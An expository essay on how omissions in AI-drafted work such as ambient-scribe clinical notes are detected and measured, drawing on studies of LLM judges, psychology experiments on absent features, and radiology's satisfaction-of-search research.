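# Catching what an AI system left out, with evidence from radiology's missed findings

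## What an omission is and how catching one is measured

An omission is something that a piece of work should contain but does not. Anyone reviewing an AI system's output has to look for omissions as well as false statements. Research on how to find omissions comes from AI evaluation and from medicine, especially radiology, where researchers have written about missed findings since the 1960s. Much of the recent AI work concerns ambient scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then signs.

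In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the AI scribe's note contained a prescription and no allergy status. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports this case from an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. No sentence in the note shows the omission, so a clinician would have to remember the conversation or go back to the recording to notice it. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, warns that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can still lack information that would change a patient's treatment.

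An automated check can miss the same thing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper, deleted a patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, from a note that had recorded it. They then gave the note and the transcript to an AI judge, meaning a language model prompted to check another model's output. This judge was the best of eight designs they had built for the comparison. In three runs it never flagged the note. A physician who did not know the judge's verdict read the note and confirmed that the allergy was missing. (The physician is one of the authors, who build evaluation tools commercially.)

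### Missing by what standard

The opposite of an omission is a stated error, which is something in the output that is false, altered or unsupported. Medical writers usually call this an error of commission. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* (2012) takes its definitions from the American report *To Err Is Human*, where an error of commission is unintentionally doing the wrong thing and an error of omission is unintentionally not doing the right thing.

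*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of a scribe that uses video as well as sound, describes a simulated patient with a prawn allergy whose allergies were recorded as "nil known". That is a stated error, and anyone with the recording can check the entry against it. If the record had contained no allergy entry, that would have been an omission. The patient would have faced much the same risk, but the reviewer would have had no words to check. The scribe made 46 mistakes across 2,160 items of information, of which 36 were stated errors and 10 were omissions.

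No note can include everything, so a missing item is an omission only relative to some standard. For a scribe's note, the standard is the consultation. For software, it is the specification, so a program without a password reset has an omission only if the client asked for one. In patient care, it is a duty, such as giving a treatment that the patient's condition calls for.

A short note may therefore leave out a good deal without being worse for it, as Fox and colleagues accept. In one borderline test case, their checking software flagged a supposedly complete note because it omitted the patient's age, which the transcript gave as 74. The physician agreed that the age was missing but did not think it was critical. Because the software was meant to flag only critical facts, Fox and colleagues counted the flag as a false alarm.

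Judgements of this kind are unreliable without a written standard. When two language models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, their agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. The number of faults found also depends on the standard, so an omission rate is hard to interpret without it. In their audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues kept the reviewing model and the evidence fixed and replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one. The share of sampled notes with at least one confirmed failure, counting stated errors as well as omissions, rose from 28% to 97%.

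The standard should also be the source itself, not someone's account of it. Researchers have often scored AI notes against reference notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. An AI note that leaves out the same fact as the clinician's note can therefore pass.

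Some omissions are borderline because clinical notes repeat information. Of the facts that Fox and colleagues traced, 32% appeared in more than one place. If an allergy is dropped from the allergy list but remains in a remark under the treatment plan, the note as a whole still contains it. Fox and colleagues treat this as a partial omission and count it separately. That seems right, because in 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a reader who checks only the expected section would not see it.

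### The author's miss and the reviewer's miss

Radiology has the same structure. The image is the source, and the radiologist's report is the output. A fracture that is visible on the image but absent from the report is an omission. The comparison also applies to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages.

| Setting | Source or standard | Output | Author | Reviewer |
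|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reading | the image | the report | the radiologist | a second reader |
| AI scribe | the consultation | the clinical note | the scribe | the signing clinician, or an AI judge |
| AI agent | the task specification | the finished work and the log of actions | the agent | the user, or an AI judge |

Most radiological errors are omissions. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) attributes 60–80% of errors to a reader not identifying an abnormality that was visible in retrospect; in the rest, the reader saw it but misjudged or misreported its significance. Eye-tracking studies divide the misses into three kinds, which all look the same in the report. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes readers whose eyes never landed on the abnormality, readers whose eyes rested on it for less than about half a second, and readers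 who studied it at length and still did not report it.

An omission usually does harm only if the author leaves something out and the reviewer then fails to notice. Satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, is an author's failure, because the people studied are searching the image themselves. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews five decades of this work. Audits of AI scribes also measure authors. Experiments with AI judges measure reviewers, as do experiments in which people check someone else's draft.

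Radiologists also have a name for the reviewer's failure, "satisfaction of report". *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes it as accepting an earlier report without reassessing the case. In the article's hypothetical example, a patient arrives with an ultrasound report of a lesion in the left breast. The radiologist finds that lesion on the mammogram, an AI tool marks it too, and the radiologist stops searching, leaving a small cluster of suspicious calcifications in the right breast unreported.

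That radiologist is the reviewer of the first report and the author of the next one, so the roles can overlap, but evidence about one role applies to the other only by analogy. Unlike an author, a reviewer starts with a finished text, which may steer the reviewer's attention towards whatever it already covers.

### Measuring a reviewer

A missed finding may never be discovered because, as Wolfe points out, a wrongly cleared patient may leave the clinic and never come back to the researcher's notice. To measure a reviewer, someone therefore has to know the right answer by other means, typically by planting the omission or having experts establish the truth beforehand. They also need items known to be flawless, which are hard to find. Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly difficult to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious.

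The *detection rate* is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags. It means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of flawless items that the reviewer flags, because a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Fox and colleagues built a deliberately naive checker that came close to this, flagging 99.0% of the notes with an omission and 98.7% of the complete ones.

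Lowering the *reporting threshold*, which is how sure a reviewer must be before flagging something, raises both rates. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025), a lower threshold for outpatients raised the detection rate of software that looks for lung nodules from 81.3% to 93.8%, though the sample was too small to distinguish this gain from chance. At the lower threshold, the software flagged 65.4% of cases, although only 5.5% had a nodule, and its overall accuracy fell from 78.0% to 37.5%.

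A change in detection may reflect a change in skill or only a change in readiness to flag findings. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017) report an example of each in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. Satisfaction of search reduced both correct and false reports by radiologists, as a higher threshold for reporting would. Fatigue reduced correct reports more than false ones, which looks more like a loss of skill.

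Researchers separate a reviewer's skill from their readiness to flag by asking for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task* (2013) explains that these ratings give the detection and false-alarm rates at any cut-off. Plotting one rate against the other at every cut-off produces the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. A reviewer who becomes more or less willing to flag moves along the same curve, while one who gets better at telling flawed cases from flawless ones moves to a higher curve.

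The *ROC area*, the area under that curve, summarizes it in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen flawed item as more suspect than a randomly chosen flawless one, with ties counting half. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found areas between 0.49 and 0.56 for AI judges that scored the completeness of medical chatbot answers in one dataset. The judges gave complete and incomplete answers nearly the same scores, so no threshold could separate the two well.

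*Paired discrimination* is a close relative, and much of the evidence on AI judges uses it. The researcher takes a complete note and makes a twin that differs only in lacking one fact. The judge scores each version separately. Then

paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs.

The best of the eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%, which comes to about 0.63 when each tie counts as half.

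This number makes the judge look better than it is, because a note and its twin differ only in the omission. Suppose a judge gives one patient's complete note 8 out of 10 and the flawed twin 7, and gives a second patient's complete note 6 and its flawed twin 5. Both pairs are in the right order, so paired discrimination is 1. But flagging every note at 7 or below also flags the second patient's complete note, and flagging only those at 5 or below misses the first patient's omission. The ROC area for the same four scores is 0.75.

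In real use, a judge sees a note without its complete version, because a clinic that had the complete version would have no reason to check the flawed one. Fox and colleagues therefore treat paired discrimination as a ceiling on a judge's ability. The design that scored 0.63 with both versions available flagged 8.3% of flawed notes and 6.5% of complete ones when it saw them singly, a gap no larger than noise.

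### Two reviewers and a hundred notes

Suppose a clinic has 100 notes and 30 of them contain an omission. Thirty is a round number based on the audit of commercial scribes, which found a confirmed omission or stated error in 31.3% of notes. Reviewer A detects 25% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Reviewer B detects 40% with a false-alarm rate of 32%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
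| Flawed notes caught, of 30 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Complete notes wrongly flagged, of 70 | 2.1 | 22.4 |
| Flawed notes left undetected | 22.5 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 35% |
| Share of unflagged notes that contain an omission | 25% | 27% |

B detects clearly more omissions than A. But it flags 34.4 notes, and the same number chosen at random would contain 10.3 omissions, so B catches fewer than two more than chance would. A flags 9.6 notes and catches 7.5 omissions, while 9.6 notes chosen at random would contain 2.9.

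B's clearances are no more informative than its flags. A note has a 30% chance of containing an omission before any review, and a 27% chance after B has passed it. A provides a short list of flagged notes worth acting on, but its clearances are not much of a safeguard either. It passes three quarters of the notes with omissions, and a clinician who assumed that the notes it passed were complete would be wrong one time in four.

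Both reviewers closely resemble methods that Fox and colleagues tested. Two of their eight judge designs gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete. These flagged 40.3% and 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 31.8% and 32.1% of the complete notes. A method that lists the facts in the transcript and checks them one at a time flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues call detection usable only if its rate exceeds the judge's false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%, which rules out reviewers like B.

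False alarms make up a larger share of flags as omissions become rarer. If only 5 of the 100 notes were flawed, A would catch 1.25 of them and wrongly flag 2.85 complete notes, so 30% of its flags would be right. B would catch 2 and wrongly flag 30.4, so a clinician would have to reread about 16 notes for every omission found.

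## Why a missing item gives the reviewer nothing to check

An omission leaves no words to check, so the reviewer has to think of the missing item unprompted. If a note leaves out warfarin, the reviewer has to think of warfarin before asking whether the note should mention it.

If that is right, stated errors should be easier to catch than omissions, for both people and AI judges. Psychologists tested related ideas long before there were AI outputs to review. Their results mostly fit the argument, but how much harder omissions are to catch varies a good deal with the task.

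### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of cause. In *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that will not start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. The seventh was "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

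Other readers got a tree with three of the branches removed. Removing branches doesn't change why cars fail, so these readers should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Readers with the full tree put 7.8 cases in that category. Those whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should have put 46.8 there, but they put 14.0. Those whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches should have put 61.1 there, but they put 22.7.

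So in the first comparison, about 39 cases should have moved to "all other problems", but only about 6 did. Readers spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Garage mechanics, who know that cars have ignition systems, did better, but they still raised "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. The diagram's layout affected judgments in a second way. Fischhoff and colleagues found that readers considered a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches.

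Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why the probability didn't change. The first was availability. People judge how common a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a removed branch no longer prompts them to think of its causes. The second was ambiguity. A reader who thinks of a faulty spark plug may file it under "other engine problems" if the ignition branch is gone. The third was credibility. A reader who trusts the diagram may assume that it already shows the main causes. They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity added to it.

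Availability is the explanation that matters most for review. The mechanics had the knowledge, and the diagram had a category for whatever it left out, but nothing prompted them to think of the missing items. A reviewer who reaches the end of a clinical note and asks "is anything missing?" is in much the same position. The comparison is limited, though, because the mechanics were estimating frequencies and had not been asked to look for missing branches.

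### Learning from what is absent

People also find it harder to learn from an absence than from a presence. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and they first observed it in pigeons in 1969. Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* describes the experiment by Newman and colleagues (1980) that firmly established it in humans.

Newman and colleagues showed people a series of cards, each with four symbols, such as a triangle or a circle. Participants guessed whether each card was "good" or "not good", then learned the right answer, and tried to work out the rule in as few cards as possible. A card was good if it had a triangle for some participants, and if it had no triangle for others. The two rules are equally simple, and each card gives the same information under either one. Participants needed 17.8 cards on average to discover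 the rule about presence and 62.9 to discover the rule about absence.

When the relevant symbol is on the card, a participant has only four symbols to consider, but a missing symbol could be anything. A participant in the "no triangle" group could suspect the triangle only by remembering that earlier cards had contained one. This explanation is plausible, but Rassin notes that nobody has tested the theoretical explanations for the effect.

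The effect is also much smaller in some tasks. Richardson and Massel (1982) gave the same people rules of both kinds, and the gap narrowed to 39 trials against 59. Rassin gave 82 students ten one-page puzzles, five with a rule about presence and five with a rule about absence. Each page showed ten groups of symbols, some with a picture of a cat, and the student had to work out what predicted the cat. On average, students solved 2.93 of the presence puzzles and 2.52 of the absence puzzles. Two in five did better on presence, two in five did equally well on both, and one in five did better on absence.

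The gap may be small because all ten groups stayed in view with no time limit. A student could see a triangle in one group and notice that the group beside it had none, whereas Newman's participants saw one card at a time and had to remember the earlier ones. If this explanation is right, much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the missing item, which would fit the fault-tree results.

### Noticing that a detail has gone

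*Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) tested a task closer to reviewing a document than learning a hidden rule is. Thirty-two students read six short accounts of everyday activities, such as making a meal. Each account had 24 actions, some general ("Karen decided what time to eat") and some with a detail ("Karen decided to eat at about 6 p.m."). The students then saw the actions again and judged whether each was the same or changed. Half the actions had gained or lost a detail. The students knew this beforehand and had seen examples.

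| | Tested the same day | Tested a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Added details noticed | 85% | 72% |
| Deleted details noticed | 61% | 34% |
| Unchanged general actions wrongly called changed | 26% | 26% |
| Unchanged detailed actions wrongly called changed | 26% | 39% |

The false alarms make the one-week result worse than it first appears. Students called a detailed action "changed" 34% of the time when it had lost its detail and 39% of the time when it had not. They could no longer tell the two apart, though they could still recognise additions. They were also no better at noticing the removal of an odd detail, such as the champagne in "she poured the champagne", than of an ordinary one, such as the milk in "she poured the milk".

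Maki found that forgetting explains only some of this. In a second experiment, another 32 students saw the general and detailed versions side by side, so they didn't have to recall the detail, and tried to pick the one they had read. When tested the same day, they chose correctly a little over 90% of the time if the original had been general, and about 80% of the time if it had been detailed.

Maki offers two explanations, one of which is that the shortened sentence is still true. If someone decided to eat at six, it is true that they decided what time to eat, so a reader who checks only whether the sentence is true will accept it. An added detail may be false, and an unexpected one usually looks false. Similarly, deleting the allergy line from a clinical note leaves every remaining sentence accurate, so a reviewer who checks each sentence for truth will approve them all.

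The direction in which people compare two versions also seems to matter. In experiments by Agostinelli and colleagues (1986), which Maki summarises, people studied line drawings and later saw versions with a part, such as a car's bumper, added or removed. They detected deletions no better than chance, even after seeing the original six times. Agostinelli and colleagues then told people what the test would involve, showed them a single object and tested them almost at once, expecting them to remember the original and compare the new drawing against it. Under those conditions, people generally noticed deletions more often than additions.

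This makes sense if people look for features of one version that the other lacks. If a bumper is missing from the copy, someone who starts from the original will come across it, because the original still has it. Looking in the note for each fact in the source is therefore a different task from looking in the source for each statement in the note, even though both compare the same two documents.

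Other studies of pictures have had conflicting results. Mondy and Coltheart report in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes* that some researchers found deletions of parts of objects easier to identify than additions, while others found the opposite for whole objects. So people are not always worse at spotting what is missing, but they do badly when they must supply the missing item from memory, as a clinician often must when signing a note.

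### A list of five medicines

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a formal version of the argument, which does not depend on memory or attention. They consider documents that amount to a set of items, such as the answer key to a test question. S* is the set of all items that belong in the document, and Ŝ is the set the author wrote. A wrongly included item is in Ŝ but not in S*, while an omitted item is in S* but not in Ŝ.

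Suppose the reviewer can name any candidate and always judge correctly whether it belongs in S*. However, it cannot check every candidate outside Ŝ, and it has no independent information about how many items S* contains or what kinds they are.

Suppose a patient takes five medicines: amlodipine, metformin, ramipril, atorvastatin and warfarin. The clinic's letter lists the first four but has ibuprofen instead of warfarin. The reviewer can phone a pharmacist who knows exactly what the patient takes but will only answer yes or no about one named drug at a time.

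The reviewer can check everything on the list by asking the pharmacist five questions. The pharmacist answers yes to four and no to ibuprofen, so the reviewer strikes out ibuprofen. The reviewer then wonders whether anything is missing and, to be thorough, asks about aspirin and insulin.

| Question | Answer if the patient takes warfarin | Answer if the patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine? | yes | yes |
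| Metformin? | yes | yes |
| Ramipril? | yes | yes |
| Atorvastatin? | yes | yes |
| Ibuprofen? | no | no |
| Aspirin? | no | no |
| Insulin? | no | no |
| Warfarin? (never asked) | yes | no |

After seven questions, the reviewer has the same answers whether the list is now complete or still lacks warfarin. To tell the difference, the reviewer has to think of warfarin, which the author failed to do. If the pharmacy stocks 1,000 drugs, the reviewer can be certain only after asking about all 995 that were not on the original list, because any drug not yet named could be the missing one.

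Chen and colleagues describe omissions as "witness-poor", meaning that little in the text reveals the error. Anyone who reads the list can challenge the mistaken ibuprofen entry, but to notice that warfarin is missing, the reviewer has to think of it without a prompt from the list.

They also limit the argument to the claim that this kind of review cannot certify that nothing is missing. Reviewers may still notice omissions. For example, a doctor who knows that the patient has an irregular heartbeat may well think of warfarin straight away. Outside information can help too. If a pharmacy record gives the number of medicines as five, a reviewer who has struck out ibuprofen knows that one is missing, but not which one.

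The argument matters less in practice when the reviewer has the source. A consultation transcript contains a finite number of facts, so a reviewer who checks the note against all of them can, in principle, establish that it is complete. The remaining difficulty is the effort and care this takes. The argument applies in full to something like a list of possible hazards, because no document contains all the candidates.

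### Planting both kinds of error

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers show the predicted gap. They took 240 definitions from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and used the words listed for each definition as its answer key. Each model reviewed every key intact, with two wrong words inserted, and with two correct words deleted. The inserted words were near misses, such as antonyms or broader terms. The model listed the words it would remove and add, and the researchers counted an error as caught only if the model named the word they had inserted or deleted.

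The reviewers were three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters.

| Reviewer | Inserted words caught | Omitted words recovered | Removals per intact key | Additions per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught inserted words about six to seven times as often as omitted ones. They added about one word even to intact keys, so they did not miss omissions simply because they never added words. The largest model recovered more omissions, but it also added more than five unsupported words to each intact key.

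These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The intact keys had only three to eight words, and the 7B model deleted about two words each time. A reviewer that deletes that large a share will remove many planted insertions by chance. WordNet also leaves out some synonyms, so a few of the "unsupported" additions may have been correct.

A second test avoids the vagueness of synonyms and accounts for false alarms. The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and each of 114 keys listed the words from a 15-word list that satisfied a mechanical rule, such as containing a double letter. The model could see the full list and the rule, so it only had to check each of the 15 words to find an omission.

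GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the insertions and 63.6% of the omissions, but it also removed words from 64.0% of intact keys and added words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate leaves 0.30 for insertions (95% interval 0.22 to 0.40) and 0.09 for omissions (95% interval from just below zero to 0.20). The rate at which the model detected omissions was therefore statistically indistinguishable from the rate at which it added words to complete keys.

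Subtracting false alarms is a harsh measure for both kinds of error, because a detection requires the exact planted word while any unnecessary edit counts as a false alarm. On the synonym keys, GPT-5.1's net score was −0.27 for omissions and 0.20 for insertions. I would put less weight on the omissions score, since a model can add many wrong synonyms but can find only a few wrong words in a list of 15.

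The word-list result is the more informative one, because the formal argument gives no reason for the model to struggle there. Every candidate was on the screen, yet the gap remained. Chen and colleagues link it to models' difficulty in writing complete lists in a single pass. That difficulty almost disappeared on word lists of this kind when they let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, so a reviewer that reasons at length may also find more omissions. They did not test whether it helps to tell the reviewer how many items to expect or to supply a checklist of categories.

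### Reviews that only strike things out

In many reviews, the reviewer mainly questions claims on the page, and the author removes any that do not hold up. Questioning those claims cannot restore anything that was left out.

In the medicines example, the original list wrongly included ibuprofen and left out warfarin, so half of its errors were omissions. The review removed ibuprofen but did not add warfarin, so the only remaining error is an omission. In Chen and colleagues' terms, precision (the share of listed items that are correct) rose from four fifths to one, while recall (the share of correct items that are listed) stayed at four fifths. Repeating the same review changes nothing, because every drug left on the list is correct.

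That assumes the reviewer never deletes a correct item. The Qwen models constantly did, and each such deletion creates a new omission. If a reviewer wrongly removes ramipril, recall falls to three fifths, and the next reviewer sees three correct drugs and has nothing to object to.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a school assessment system they ran, in which models wrote answer keys and then reviewed them adversarially. Wrongly included answers became less common from one round to the next, while omitted answers became more common. Among the faulty keys, an evaluator diagnosed 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. On a rerun with identical items of this type, the same evaluator repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts, so these counts are much better evidence of the shift's direction than of its size.

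## Why radiologists who find one abnormality miss the next

Finding one fault may make people less likely to notice others. Radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to report a second, an effect called satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review of mammography, describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a mass there, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A later CT scan showed a second mass, in her left breast, which was also cancer. When radiologists went back to the mammogram, they saw an asymmetry in the left breast that had been missed at the first reading.

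One case cannot show that finding the first cancer caused the radiologist to miss the asymmetry. The asymmetry may have been so faint that a radiologist would have overlooked it anyway. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to know how often radiologists report the same abnormality when it is the only one present.

### The same film with and without a nodule

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, designed the experiment that became the standard in radiology. They took chest films with real abnormalities and made a second version of each by adding an artificial nodule, a small round spot in the lung. The nodule never overlapped the original abnormality, so the abnormality looked the same in both versions. The researchers scored only what readers reported about the original abnormality.

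The average ROC area for the original abnormalities was lower when the nodule was present (p = 0.025). Greater caution alone would not explain this decrease.

The effect can occur even when the two abnormalities are on different films. In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues used 46 cases in which one film from a patient's series showed a subtle fracture. In one condition, the patient's other films showed no fracture. In the other, the researchers replaced one of those films with one that showed a fracture. Readers detected the subtle fracture less accurately in cases where they had reported the added one.

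In a 2000 study of bone X-rays by Ashman and colleagues, readers detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third findings, as reported in Taylor's *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (2017). These figures exaggerate how much finding one abnormality hinders finding the next, because they compare different abnormalities. Readers tend to find the most obvious one first, so the later ones would probably have been missed more often even if each had appeared alone.

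The drop is smaller when the comparison uses the same abnormalities. In the 1990 experiment and a 2000 repeat combined, readers reported about 52% of the original abnormalities without the nodule and 45% with it.

### Seeing less or reporting less

Fewer reports can mean poorer recognition or only a higher reporting threshold.

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with digital images, which had replaced film by then. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half the images showed a real abnormality, such as pneumonia, a rib fracture or an enlarged heart. The radiologists rated their confidence, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient reporting thresholds.

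| | Without nodule | With nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Real abnormalities reported (average of strictest and most lenient thresholds) | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| False reports, not counting nodules (same average) | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| Real abnormalities reported when the false-alarm rate is 10% | 32.9% | 32.6% |

When the nodule was present, readers reported fewer real abnormalities but also fewer false ones. They were less willing to report abnormalities (p < 0.001), but at the same false-alarm rate, they were about as accurate with the nodule as without it (p = 0.93). They also spent about as long on each image (p = 0.58), so there was no sign that they searched less.

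When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed the earlier film experiments, they found that the nodule had made readers less accurate and more reluctant to report abnormalities, although nobody had noticed the reluctance at the time. By 2015, the nodule still made readers more reluctant but no longer made them less accurate. They do not know why this changed, but suggest that changes in training and practice may have played a part. Krupinski and colleagues found a shift of similar size in their fatigue study, where correct reports fell from 39% to 33% and false reports from 10% to 5%.

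After finding one abnormality, a radiologist may become worse at recognising the next or more reluctant to report it, and these problems call for different remedies. A reader who has not recognised the second abnormality needs to look again, or have someone else look. Encouraging that reader to report more freely would mostly add false alarms. If the reader noticed something but decided not to mention it, another search is not needed, and it might help more to ask for a confidence rating for every suspicious area and let someone else decide which ones to follow up.

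In the 2015 experiment, undoing the shift would have restored about 6 correct reports per 100 abnormal images, along with about 4 false reports per 100 normal ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a false report, since an unnecessary biopsy is far worse than rereading a paragraph.

A more thorough search does not seem to remove the reluctance. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, it persisted even though a spoken checklist directed the readers' search.

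### Looked at and still missed

Eye tracking shows that radiologists usually look at the abnormalities they miss, which should rarely happen if they simply stopped searching after the first find. Adamo and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Samuel and colleagues in which readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed on chest films.

Readers do not look more briefly at other abnormalities when a film also contains a nodule. Berbaum's *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* reports that readers looked for 9.4 seconds at abnormalities they missed on films with a nodule and 9.5 seconds at abnormalities they detected on films without one. Among missed abnormalities, the gaze time was 7.80 seconds with a nodule and 7.45 seconds without.

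However, a long look at an abnormality does not show whether the reader failed to recognise it or considered it and dismissed it. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, tried to find out by having 20 observers describe aloud what they were attending to as they read 58 chest films. Adamo and colleagues take the results to mean that failures of recognition were the more common cause of misses. Taylor emphasises that talking reduced the misses and attributes this to better decisions. Because talking changed the effect under study, the experiment cannot settle how radiologists miss abnormalities when they read in silence.

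The pattern is different in simpler tasks. When people search for a letter T among similar shapes, they never look at about half of the second targets they miss. Adamo and colleagues suggest the difference arises because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas a T can be anywhere.

### Stopping early

The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the oldest explanation, which dates from the 1960s. In that account, a radiologist who has found one abnormality feels satisfied that the image makes sense and stops searching too soon.

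The first test went against the idea that radiologists miss a second abnormality because they stop searching after finding the first. Berbaum's group timed ten observers reading chest films for *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991). The observers spent about as long on a film with an added nodule as on the same film without it, even though they missed more of the other abnormalities when the nodule was there. In laboratory searches, too, people rarely stop immediately after finding a first target.

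In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that a reader who finds a nodule can cut the rest of the search short without spending less total time on the scan, because examining and reporting the nodule may take up the time saved. They cite a 2013 study by Berbaum's group of chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices. The readers, most of them still in training, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices around an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan, where they might have found something else. Their total time hardly changed.

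Hollingworth and colleagues therefore designed a task that let them measure search time separately. Participants looked for "ghosts", semi-transparent happy or angry faces hidden in photographs of forests and jungles. The photographs were dense with contours, somewhat like dense breast tissue, and the faces had no sharp edges. Participants had no set of separate objects to check one by one, so they could not know when they had checked everything.

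The researchers used software to measure how closely each face resembled different parts of the background, then used the results to place one face where it was fairly obvious and another where it was faint. Each of 36 scenes had a version with both faces, one with only the obvious face and one with only the faint face. Each participant saw one version of each scene. Another 24 scenes had one obvious face or none. Participants clicked on each face they found, answered three short questions about it and went back to searching. They had 30 minutes for all 60 scenes.

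Sixty people without radiology training found 95.0% of the obvious faces, whether or not a faint one also appeared. They found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of the same faces beside an obvious one.

They also stopped searching sooner after finding one face. When a faint face was the only one and they missed it, they searched for 16.5 seconds on average. When they found the obvious face but missed the faint one, they searched for 12.8 seconds, not counting the time they spent answering questions.

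In scenes with only an obvious face, the average time each participant kept searching after finding it ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Those who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), and the presence of an obvious face reduced their detection of faint faces less (r = −0.32). The second correlation is the better test of whether longer searching helps after a first find, since a careful searcher would find more faint faces in any scene. It accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. Because participants chose how long to search, it doesn't show how many misses a longer search would prevent.

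Eighteen radiologists at a congress in Vienna did a shorter version of the experiment. They found 68.5% of faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with an obvious one. They spent 31.9 seconds on scenes where they missed a lone faint face, but 21.2 seconds on scenes where they found the obvious face and missed the faint one. The 21.2 seconds includes time spent answering the questions, which took the lay participants about 4 seconds, so the true gap in search time was probably larger.

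The participants' expertise in reading medical images evidently did not protect them, but they were a small group looking for faces under time pressure. The result makes early stopping a serious possible explanation again, but does not show how much it matters in a hospital. It also does not explain why readers of some chest films looked straight at the abnormality and still missed it.

### A correction for easy finds

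To study what happens after someone finds a first target, researchers often count only the trials in which the obvious target was found first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this creates an apparent effect even when finding the first target has none. If a searcher spots the faint target first, it was probably easy to find on that occasion. The usual method discards that success from the two-target trials but keeps equally easy successes in the single-target trials.

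If finding the obvious face in the forest experiment has no effect on the search for the faint one, a participant who finds the obvious face in 100 two-face scenes should also find the faint face in 58.3 of them, the same rate as when it is alone.

In some of those scenes, the faint face would come first. Participants found both faces in 46.7% of two-face scenes, with the obvious face first in 41.1% and the faint face first in 5.6%. The faint face therefore came first in 12% of double finds, which corresponds to 7.0 of the 58.3 finds. Discarding those scenes leaves 51.3 finds in 93.0 scenes, or 55.2%. The detection rate falls by 3 points even though the first find is assumed to do no harm.

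In general,

expected rate = (p × q) ÷ (p × q + 1 − p),

where p is the detection rate for the faint target alone and q is the share of double finds in which the obvious target came first. Here p is 0.583 and q is 0.88. Hollingworth and colleagues report an expected rate of 55.4%, probably because they made the calculation for each participant and then averaged.

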